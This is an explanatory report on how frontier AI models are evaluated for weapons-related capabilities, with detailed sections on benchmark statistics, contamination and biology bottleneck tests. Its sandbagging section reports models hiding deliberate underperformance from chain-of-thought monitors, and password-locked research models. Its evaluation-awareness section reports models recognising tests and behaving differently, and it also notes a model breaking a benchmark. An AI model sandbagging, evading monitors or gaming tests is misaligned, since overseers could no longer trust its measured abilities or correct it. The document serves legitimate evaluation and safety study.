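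The results of even a well-run test become dated because people find better prompts and build better tools after a model's release, often quickly. These may let the model pass a test it previously failed. The Forum suggests leaving a margin below the threshold, treating results as valid for a limited time, or both. Developers may also set a date for reassessment.

The Forum does not say how large the margin should be. The gains from larger token budgets suggest that it would sometimes have to be large. With a threshold of 50%, for example, a model that scored 42% at the usual budget could cross it after an average gain of 12 points. A margin based on the average gain would still be too small for the models that gain most.

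### Deliberate underperformance

In April 2025 the Forum wrote that sandbagging by a model on its own initiative did "not yet appear to be a significant risk". Some developers were already taking precautions, such as cross-checking answers and analysing a model's reasoning. Later tests show that at least one model has become much better at hiding sandbagging when told to do it.

OpenAI instructed Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Both models' accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. Another AI system, the monitor, then checked the reasoning each model wrote before answering (its chain of thought) for signs of sandbagging. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. It caught none of Astra's on 50 programming tasks.

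The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which covers a model's actions as well as its reasoning, caught almost no sandbagging by either model on the multiple-choice questions. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these experiments measure what a model can do when instructed. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag and mentioned the monitor, but didn't ask it to evade detection, the model did not try to hide what it was doing. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging. This is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI's results show how much a monitor can miss, though Anthropic's monitor may work better.

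Reading a model's chain of thought can reveal deliberate failure only if the model needs to write its plan down, and deliberate failure may need very little planning. AISI estimated that Astra, without writing any reasoning, could solve half the mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes. The equivalent time for Sol was under 4 minutes. Memorised problems may have inflated the estimate for Astra. However, when OpenAI asked Astra to work secretly on mathematics problems that required long written reasoning, a monitor that could see everything caught it every time.

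Evaluators can also look for hidden ability by altering the model itself. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes adding random noise to a model's weights. Noise steadily lowers an honest model's score, but it can raise the score of a model that is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) by disrupting whatever suppresses its performance. Another method is to train the model briefly on good examples of the task. Researchers tested this on models they had trained to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A few high-quality examples often restored the full ability.

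Both checks have worked on models that researchers had instructed or trained to underperform, but sandbagging that arises on its own might behave differently. The checks also require access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have. If a model fails consistently, writes nothing revealing and doesn't improve after such changes, evaluators cannot tell it from one that lacks the ability.

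### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Most of the evidence on evaluation awareness comes from tests of how models behave, such as whether they deceive people. Developers usually measure it by counting how often a model's outputs mention that it may be in a test.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it thought it was being tested, or something similar, in about 13% of cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* (September 2025). Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more often than earlier models. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

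Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of test awareness in 41% of Astra's runs, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 51%. Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because of this awareness and because it had only three days for testing. Percentages from different tests aren't comparable, but every comparison within a company shows an increase.

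More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 real coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, so the difference didn't depend on voiced awareness.

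A model's awareness that it is being tested is harder to rule out when the model doesn't mention it. Anthropic identified patterns of internal activity in Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content and suppressed them. The model then mentioned tests much less and, in some cases, misbehaved more, although Transformer reports that it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. For the 5.2 models, Anthropic combines this kind of internal study with monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use and external testing. It acknowledges that the models' suspicion makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

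The concern for capability tests is that a model that can tell when it is being tested could deliberately underperform (sandbag) only then. To do so without instructions, it would have to recognise the test, hide the deliberate failure and have some reason to fail. Astra often recognises tests and can hide deliberate failure, but in OpenAI's experiments the testers' instructions gave it the reason to fail.

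### Languages other than English

Most CBRN and cyber tests are in English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that this may understate what models can do, because some relevant technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages. The Forum doesn't estimate the size of the effect, which may be small if a model can use what it learned in one language to answer in another.

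Grading answers is also difficult. In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Automated graders differed materially from human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. The exercise tested safeguards against several kinds of harm, not weapons-related skills, but a capability test that relied on the same kind of grader could be misgraded in the same way.

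The Forum recommends checking automated graders separately in each language and reporting results by language, including how much the human graders disagreed. An overall score could hide a language in which the grading failed. The Forum also prefers questions written by native speakers, because translation can shift a question's meaning and miss local context.

Uplift studies also need a separate baseline in each language, because a control group searching the web in Telugu may find less than one searching in English. Building these tests requires native speakers who are also experts in the weapons or cyber field, and export controls can restrict who may handle the questions. Because people speak more than 7,000 languages, the Forum suggests full testing for a few priority languages, basic coverage for some others and a minimum safety standard for the rest.

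## Comparing a new model with an older one

The quickest way to assess a new model is to compare its scores on automated benchmarks with those of a model the developer has already assessed. The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks that track broad abilities such as mathematical reasoning and scientific understanding, so that developers can draw some conclusions about dangerous fields without testing every one. The benchmarks should also leave room for better models to score higher, and results shouldn't depend on how a question is worded. Developers may begin with part of a large benchmark and run the rest only if the first scores come close to a level of concern.

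During training, before benchmarks are informative, developers can measure a model's perplexity on scientific or technical text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones. Lower perplexity suggests a better grasp of the subject, but a model that predicts virology papers well may still be unable to help with an experiment.

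The comparison can support the conclusion that the new model is less capable than one the developer judged safe without safeguards, or that it is about as capable as one that needed them. In the second case, the developer can reuse the older model's safeguards, but this requires extra evidence because they might be easier to bypass on the new model, even if its benchmark scores are the same.

A relative capability assessment takes only days because most of the questioning and marking is automated. The Forum estimates that a bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results raise questions. Benchmarks are also fairly cheap. Running Anthropic's Fable 5 through the ten evaluations in an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, cost $9,940, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs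 twice as much*.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers includes this kind of comparison. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a model can count as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on every relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also not foresee any materially different route to harm or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. Such a model needs no independent external evaluation, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets its developer skip publishing a summary of the model's safety report. A weak comparison could therefore allow a developer to skip several other checks.

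### The statistics of "no more capable"

To claim that a new model is no more capable than an old one, a developer first has to set a margin, which is the largest gain in score that would be too small to matter. The data support the claim if the upper end of the confidence interval for the gain is below the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test, which researchers use to show that a new model isn't meaningfully worse than an old one. Safety assessors have to reverse this test, because they need to show that the new model isn't meaningfully better.

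Suppose that on a benchmark of 200 questions the old model scores 60% and the new one 64%. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 3.46 percentage points for the old model and 3.39 for the new one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives two ways to combine these errors. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.46² + 3.39²), or 4.85 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 13.5.

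But both models answered the same questions, and questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Comparing the models question by question removes the noise they share. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the standard error falls to √(3.46² + 3.39² − 2 × 0.5 × 3.46 × 3.39), or 3.43 points. The interval narrows to 4 ± 6.7 points, or −2.7 to 10.7.

Both intervals include zero, so neither shows that the new model is better, but they don't show that the models are equal either. With a margin of 5 points, or even 10, the developer could not claim that the new model is no more capable than the older one.

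The lack of a significant difference between two models does not prove that they are equivalent, though people often treat it as proof. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original, and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Those claims are about efficiency, but the same reasoning applies to safety.

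The choice of margin can decide the result. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzle. Using a margin of 10 points, it classed four models' performance in the two languages as equivalent despite statistically detectable gaps of up to 4.8 points. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on practical importance. For a dangerous capability, this would require knowing how many benchmark points make a difference to an attacker, which is still an open question.

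A larger benchmark makes the claim easier to prove. In the example, the models get different results on about 24% of the questions. If the models were equally capable, the developer would need about 750 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the new model is less than 5 points better, or about 4,700 questions for a 2-point margin. If the new model were 2 points better, the developer would need about 2,100 questions for the same chance of showing that the difference is less than 5 points.

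Asking each question several times also helps, because a model's answers may vary. Miller calculates that on a 198-question test, under plausible assumptions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one would reduce the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons, variation between answers to the same question usually causes more noise than the choice of questions. But repetition can't remove the uncertainty due to having only 198 questions.

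Published error bars may also be too narrow. Questions about the same passage, or translations of one question, aren't independent evidence. Miller found that allowing for this could triple the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Correcting for that would widen the example's margin from plus or minus 6.7 points to between 11 and 17.

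The EU's requirement that a new model score no higher than the older one on any benchmark needs some tolerance for noise. If two equally capable models took ten independent benchmarks, the new one would almost certainly score higher on at least one by luck. But if a developer ignores any gain within a benchmark's margin of error, a shorter, noisier benchmark makes the requirement easier to meet. If the upper end of the gain's confidence interval must instead fall below a fixed margin, more noise makes the requirement harder to meet. The chapter calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" but gives no number.

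Models with identical scores can have different abilities. In 145 of the comparisons that Singh collected, a compressed model and its original had the same accuracy, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right. A new model could do better than an older one on the most dangerous questions and worse on harmless ones, and still get the same total score.

### Near a threshold, and beyond the benchmark

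A rough comparison is good enough when both models are far below a threshold. Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous at about 80% on a biology benchmark, give or take 10 points. A rise from 40% to 44% leaves the new model well below that range, but an equal rise from 68% to 72% may take it past the threshold.

Equal gains in benchmark score don't always mean equal gains in ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each benchmark. On such a curve, moving from 90% to 95% takes nearly twice as much improvement in underlying ability as moving from 50% to 60%.

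Comparing each model only with its predecessor also allows small increases in risk to accumulate. With a 5-point margin, four releases could add 20 points. The Forum notes that developers may set in advance a rise in performance or a length of time that triggers a fuller assessment, however distant the threshold seems. The EU chapter requires reference models to have completed a full assessment, but exempts models already on the market when the chapter was published in July 2025, unless there is other reason to think their risks are unacceptable.

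Comparing two models' test scores can miss new abilities. A model that can interpret video of laboratory work might score the same as its predecessor on written biology questions but be much more useful to a beginner in the laboratory. The Forum advises developers to ask experts whether a new ability changes what an attacker could do. If it does, the ability may need its own assessment, even if the model scores lower than its predecessor on standard benchmarks. Some new features, such as basic computer use or a longer context (the amount of text a model can handle at once), may add little risk.

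Giving models tools can change which one scores higher. In scores collected by R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 beat the earlier Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam by 59.0% to 56.8% without tools, but with tools Mythos 5 scored 64.5% to the older model's 64.7%.

### Saturated benchmarks

The Forum's April 2025 list of common benchmarks included LAB-Bench, which tests models on practical biology research tasks, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which tests knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. It also included SWE-bench for autonomous ability and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, for general knowledge.

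Leading models now score close to the maximum on SWE-bench Verified and on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. The December 2025 scores below come from Buntz's *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). Most of the June 2026 scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as reported by R&D World and, for GPQA Diamond, by jc-aiwiki. The FrontierMath scores come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

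| Benchmark | Subject | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 87% to 93.8% (leading models, December 2025) | 94.1% (Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software problems | 76.2% to 80.9% (leading models, December 2025) | 95.5% (Mythos 5, June 2026) |
| FrontierMath, tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | Below 10% (Opus 4.5, early 2026) | 88% (Fable 5, June 2026) |

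R&D World's table compares the leading models on software, general knowledge and computer use, but not on LAB-Bench or WMDP, the two benchmarks on the Forum's list most closely related to weapons.

A saturated benchmark can make a new model look safer than it is. If the old model scores 95%, no new model can beat it by more than 5 points, so a large advance could look negligible. Noise makes such small differences even harder to detect. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of 94% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

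Developers have moved on to harder benchmarks. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the programming benchmark FrontierSWE v2 in November 2026, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1 and 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A developer that changes benchmarks has to run the reference model again on the new one, because scores from the old benchmark can't be compared with the new model's results.

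### Contamination and faulty questions

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found that every model tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had test material in its training data (contamination). When prompted, each could reproduce the original bug fixes or specific details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

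OpenAI also had engineers review 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many tests rejected correct solutions because they checked for details missing from the task description. OpenAI considered the faulty problems extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

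Mythos 5 nevertheless scored 95.5% four months later. Even if it solved all the other problems, it must have passed about 60 of the faulty ones. Memorisation is a likely explanation, although a strong model might also guess what a hidden test will check.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, while others accepted incomplete solutions.

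The effect of contamination on a relative assessment depends on which model was trained on the test answers. If only the new model was, it looks stronger than it is, and the developer is likely to test it further. If only the old model was, perhaps because the developer later cleaned its training data, the new model looks weaker than it is, and the developer may not test it further.

A developer can also train a model for a type of question without using the actual questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must work out, compared with a previous record of 7.8%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, credited better reasoning. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private benchmark of similar games, and did worse than Opus 4.8 when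 a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it may have trained the model on similar games, but there is no evidence that it used the actual ones.

### Differences in set-up

A fair comparison requires prompting both models in the same style, and the Forum also advises testing them at comparable stages of development. Small choices in testing can affect scores more than the difference between the models. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's responses, its score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

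Safeguards can have a similar effect. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, scored 84.3%. Digital Applied (2026) reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8 after a refusal.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Anthropic took rivals' scores from the rivals' publications instead of retesting their models, so the scores were obtained with different prompts, tools and amounts of computing power.

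### Composite indices

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope (how sharply scores rise with ability) for each benchmark. Epoch fits all of these together, so that a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))). Because results overlap across models and benchmarks, Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if no single benchmark suits both. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

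The index reduces the problem of saturation and depends less on any one faulty benchmark. It can also show when a model has improved much faster than the trend. It is less useful for showing that a dangerous skill hasn't grown, because losses in other fields can cancel out a gain in that skill. In a simple average of five benchmarks, a 16-point gain in virology and a 4-point loss on each of the other four would leave the score unchanged.

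Epoch warns that specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber, and the cyber index includes benchmarks that the general one leaves out. Developers can also inflate a model's score on an index by training for the component benchmarks. In October 2026, Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had begun publishing reviews of benchmark quality, and reported that GPT-6 Astra had found a way to break one of Epoch's own benchmarks, which is based on a board game.

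The choice of benchmarks can also change the ranking. Artificial Analysis revised its index twice within a week, dropping GPQA Diamond as saturated and adding new tests. Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra 66 to 61 before the changes and 57 to 55 after the first, and the two tied at 53 after the second, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report. Artificial Analysis also raised the share of hidden tests from 20% to 45% to make memorisation harder. A developer comparing two models on such an index would need to score both on the same version.

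## Testing for the skills that hold attackers back

If a model outperforms every model already assessed, comparing it with them can't rule out that it is dangerous. Its developer may still be able to use a bottleneck assessment to show that it lacks a skill that an attack requires. Among CBRN weapons, biological weapons have the most detailed public tests of this kind.

### From a barrier to a verdict

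The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to begin by having specialists study past cases and identify what an attacker would find hard. These difficulties depend on the threat model. Helping someone build a weapon takes different abilities from helping them steal one, so a test for one scenario is weak evidence about the other.

Testers can't ask anyone to make a real pathogen, so they use a safe substitute that draws on the same skill, such as questions about failed experiments. They gauge its difficulty by having people of known expertise attempt it. The Forum notes that these people's scores depend on how much time they have, whether they are allowed to look things up, whether they have an incentive to do well and whether their expertise fits the risk. If experts work in a hurry and from memory, the baseline will be low and a false alarm more likely, but if they have plenty of time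 and help, a dangerous model might score below them.

The last step is to score the model and judge whether the bottleneck remains. The Forum describes the level of a human expert, especially one with a PhD in the field, as a natural threshold. If a novice using the model performs well below that level, developers can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. The approach assumes that people with much less than expert ability don't pose an unacceptable risk. Developers can also use realistic simulations to learn which test scores correlate with success in those simulations. Where they have neither, they rely on specialists' judgment and add a safety margin.

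### Why one missing skill can be enough

Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker who fails at any of them fails altogether. If each *p* is the chance of completing a step after succeeding at the ones before it, the chance of completing the attack is:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

If four steps of an attack each have a 0.8 chance of success and the fifth has a 0.05 chance, the whole attack has a chance of 0.8⁴ × 0.05, or about 2%. A model that raises the hard step to 0.5 raises the total to about 20%. A model that makes the other four steps certain without helping with the hard one raises it only to 5%, because the whole attack can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step. A developer who shows that a model doesn't help with the hard step has therefore set an upper limit on the risk without testing the other steps.

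The limit holds only if attackers have to take that step. Suppose an untested route leads to the same point, and attackers using the model have a 40% chance of completing it. An attacker who tries both routes gets past that point 43% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.6). The chance of completing the attack rises to about 18%, although the model still fails the test.

Experts may also choose the wrong step to test. Suppose attackers already succeed half the time at the step experts consider hard, but only 5% of the time at a different one. Their overall chance of success is then 1.3%. A model that raises success at the neglected step to 50% raises the overall chance to 13% without doing any better on the test. The Forum gives the example of a model that fails at thinking up new biological threats but helps an attacker in a way that nobody evaluated.

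An attacker can also get past the barrier by combining models. Suppose the hard step has two halves. One model completes the first half 90% of the time and the second half 10% of the time, and another model has the reverse rates. Either model alone completes the step 9% of the time. Using each model for the half it does well raises that to 81%, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds to 33%. Better tools can have the same effect.

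These numbers are invented, and developers have no reliable figures for the real steps. Experts reason about the chain of steps to decide what to test, then judge the result without calculating a probability.

### Five signs that a barrier is falling

Because any one bottleneck could be the wrong one to test, the Frontier Model Forum recommends looking at several abilities together. It lists five that would strongly suggest a model has reached the shared biology threshold, if the model is significantly better at them than the other resources people have. The table also shows the kinds of test the Forum considers suitable for each.

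| Ability | Suitable tests |
|---|---|
| Producing or judging ideas for biological threats through expert-level scientific reasoning | Red teaming by biosafety experts; possibly uplift studies |
| Helping to acquire materials and equipment | Possibly uplift studies |
| Helping with design and formulation, for example by troubleshooting protocols | Uplift studies |
| Helping with release | Possibly uplift studies |
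| Carrying out biological research and development autonomously | Benchmarks and representative laboratory tasks |

For three of the five abilities, the only tests the Forum suggests are uplift studies, which need human participants. Developers also use automated tests as cheaper proxies, but these cover the five abilities unevenly. Anthropic ran five kinds of automated biology test on Claude Mythos 5.1, covering acquiring pathogens, practical virology, evading the screening done by companies that make DNA to order, and designing biological sequences. None of them measures whether the model can help with releasing a pathogen, which Anthropic leaves to its red teams.

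The Forum says that no single evaluation is likely to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) uses 322 troubleshooting questions as a proxy for skill at getting virus experiments to work. It covers fundamentals and tacit knowledge (what people learn by doing the work) in subjects such as isolating viruses and growing tissue. SecureBio chose methods with both peaceful and harmful uses and left out overtly hazardous material.

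Experts scored 22.1% on average, and Anthropic treats any model that matches them as notable.

In SecureBio's multiple-choice format, an answer must include every correct option, so virologists who average 22% may know much more than a fifth of their subject. Suppose a question has five statements to accept or reject. Someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, gets all five right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵). A score of 58% would correspond to about 90% accuracy on each statement, so under these assumptions a model with that score makes well under half as many errors per statement as the average expert.

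The table shows published scores from 2026. The figures for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from SecureBio, including its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and those for the Claude models come from Anthropic.

| Who took the test | Tester | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts (average) | – | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | SecureBio | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | SecureBio | About 54% |
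| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 58% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 59% |

Small differences between the models' scores mean little. Anthropic recently updated its version of the test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56% on the old version, but Mythos 5 scored higher on the new one. The gap between the models and the average expert is far too large to be explained by a change of that size.

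GPT-5.5 also beat every individual expert who took the test. According to SecureBio, it was the second model to do so, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These comparisons are less precise than the model's own score because SecureBio often gave experts only some of the questions. Only one expert outscored GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio, a harder SecureBio test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and that expert had answered just two questions.

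SecureBio has built similar tests for other laboratory skills, with similar results. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four of its knowledge tests, including one on general molecular biology and one on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse.

### When models outscore the experts

The VCT is not saturated. A score of 58% leaves plenty of room for improvement, so the test can still measure differences in knowledge between models. But it can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, because current models score far above the experts. A score well below the experts' would have suggested that a model couldn't supply the expertise a beginner lacks.

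A high VCT score doesn't prove that the model would get a beginner through the work. The Forum's expert-level rule concerns a novice using a model, whereas the VCT tests a model alone on questions that a specialist has already framed. In a laboratory, a beginner would have to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it accurately, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand.

Anthropic found evidence of this gap when it tested Mythos 5.1. The model gave overly optimistic plans and sometimes guessed at quantities. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic fellows with scientific training, who were not on its panel of weapons experts, found they had to use their own knowledge to phrase questions that produced useful answers.

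Sceptics raise the more basic objection that physical obstacles matter more than knowledge. In *Do the Biorisk Evaluations of AI Labs Actually Measure the Risk*, Epoch AI accepts that existing tests arguably miss these obstacles, but is unsure how much weight the objection deserves. Epoch thinks only physical trials with human participants are likely to resolve the question.

Without such evidence, companies have treated uncertainty as a reason for caution. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI treated that product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice. OpenAI gave later models the same designation, as its *GPT-5.6 August Update* shows. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 "may" cross its threshold for known weapons, and applied the safeguards as if it did.

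Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons, is based on a bottleneck, the shortage of world-leading specialists. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few such specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. A test calibrated to ordinary experts can't show whether a model meets that standard, so Anthropic compares models with more skilled people. In one exercise, participants receive measurements for a set of RNA sequences without being told what was measured. They then predict the values for other sequences and design new ones that should score highly. The baseline is 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology.

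Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of the human participants on design and above the 90th on prediction. One of its eight attempts beat the best human at prediction. Anthropic calls the ability this exercise measures necessary but insufficient for designing new biological sequences, so a high score is an early warning but doesn't prove that a model can design them.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique posted on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the comparison between humans and the model was fair. The humans had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The review estimates that those tokens cost $50, that a comparable scientist earns $150 to $250 an hour, and that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. If so, the test understates the model's ability relative to the humans'.

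Because Mythos 5.1 did well on most automated tests, Anthropic relied largely on expert judgment to conclude that it had not crossed the higher threshold. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare and crucial insights of the kind a world-leading expert could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert gave a 4. Anthropic cites the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, occasional misreading of the literature and badly calibrated technical advice.

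The review agrees with this conclusion but notes that it may depend on fewer than ten experts. It also questions whether developers will have time for such labour-intensive testing as models improve faster, and calls for new automated tests aimed at the remaining bottlenecks.

Automated tests don't always measure a skill reliably, however. Anthropic plans to retire its test of whether models can get DNA orders past screening. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten viruses, but the automated grader can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that wouldn't produce a functioning virus. The low score is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the skill.

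### Agents and biological tools

Attackers are held back partly by a lack of skill with specialised software, such as biological AI models that predict the structure of proteins or the effects of genetic changes. A user has to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, interpret the output and often write code. RAND, an American research organisation, describes the need for this expertise as a barrier to misuse by non-experts, but says AI agents may erode it.

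An agent and a biological tool can complement each other like the two models with opposite strengths. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that the combination may have capabilities that testers would miss by examining each part alone. It says agents may let people with little training use existing capabilities and may help experts design things that were previously impractical. A test against a novice baseline could detect the first effect but miss the second.

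The Forum therefore wants developers to test agents with the tools, on tasks that take many steps. It also wants them to test whether an agent can rebuild a restricted tool from public information such as scientific papers. If agents can do that, restricting access to the original is a weaker barrier than it seems.

Early results suggest that they often can. In one of SecureBio's tests, an agent receives the scientific paper describing a biological AI tool and has to reproduce the tool. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' published performance on average, according to SecureBio. These were published tools, so the result may not apply to tools whose developers withheld important details.

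Refusals make this kind of test hard to interpret. SecureBio also has a set of nine tasks that follow a protein-design project from planning to choosing the best candidates. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results yet on every task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5, the previous model, often stated a refusal and then completed part or all of the task anyway. It stated a refusal in every run of the planning task, yet many of its answers met a good number of the criteria. Counting every stated refusal as a failure would therefore have shown no ability on that task.

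SecureBio's specialists found that GPT-5.6 Sol, even with refusals removed, needed human input because its judgment and perspective were limited. They also found that it gave experts meaningful help with tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses, which an assessment of full autonomy alone would have missed.

### Chemical weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a single threshold covering both chemical and biological weapons, but there is much less public evidence on chemistry than on biology. All the automated weapons-related tests Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1 concern biology. For chemistry, it reported ratings from three experts. Two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it 0, meaning that it provided nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search.

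With so few experts, we can't tell whether the third found a real weakness, chose a harder scenario or was less skilled at prompting the model. An average would hide the disagreement, and a fourth expert could shift the overall result in either direction. High virology scores don't help much, because working out why a virus failed to grow takes different skills from making a chemical safely and in quantity.

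Biological risk gets more attention than chemical risk elsewhere too. Anthropic's safety report for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview has one section on chemical risk and several on biological risk. By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published several briefs on AI and biology but none devoted to chemical weapons. Besides the VCT, the Forum also helped fund a test set of about 1,000 prompts on threats from bacteria, according to its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*.

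### Nuclear and radiological weapons

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) identifies access to high-quality nuclear material as the main barrier to nuclear weapons. Governments and operators protect this material with several independent layers of physical and digital security. By the chain argument, a model that explained all the science perfectly would leave this hardest step almost unchanged.

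The Forum reached this view through workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). Participants concentrated on the security of civilian sites and left out weapon design because it requires extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The experts said the two most severe outcomes were the theft of material that might be usable in a nuclear device and sabotage that releases radiation.

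AI might still weaken the layers of protection indirectly. The experts suggested that it could combine scattered public information to reveal a site's weaknesses, help plan an attack or deceive staff. The Forum considers these ideas preliminary. It also notes that the same abilities would help someone attack other infrastructure, so it is hard to identify specifically nuclear knowledge to test. It suggests that testing and strengthening the defences of nuclear sites may be more useful than testing models.

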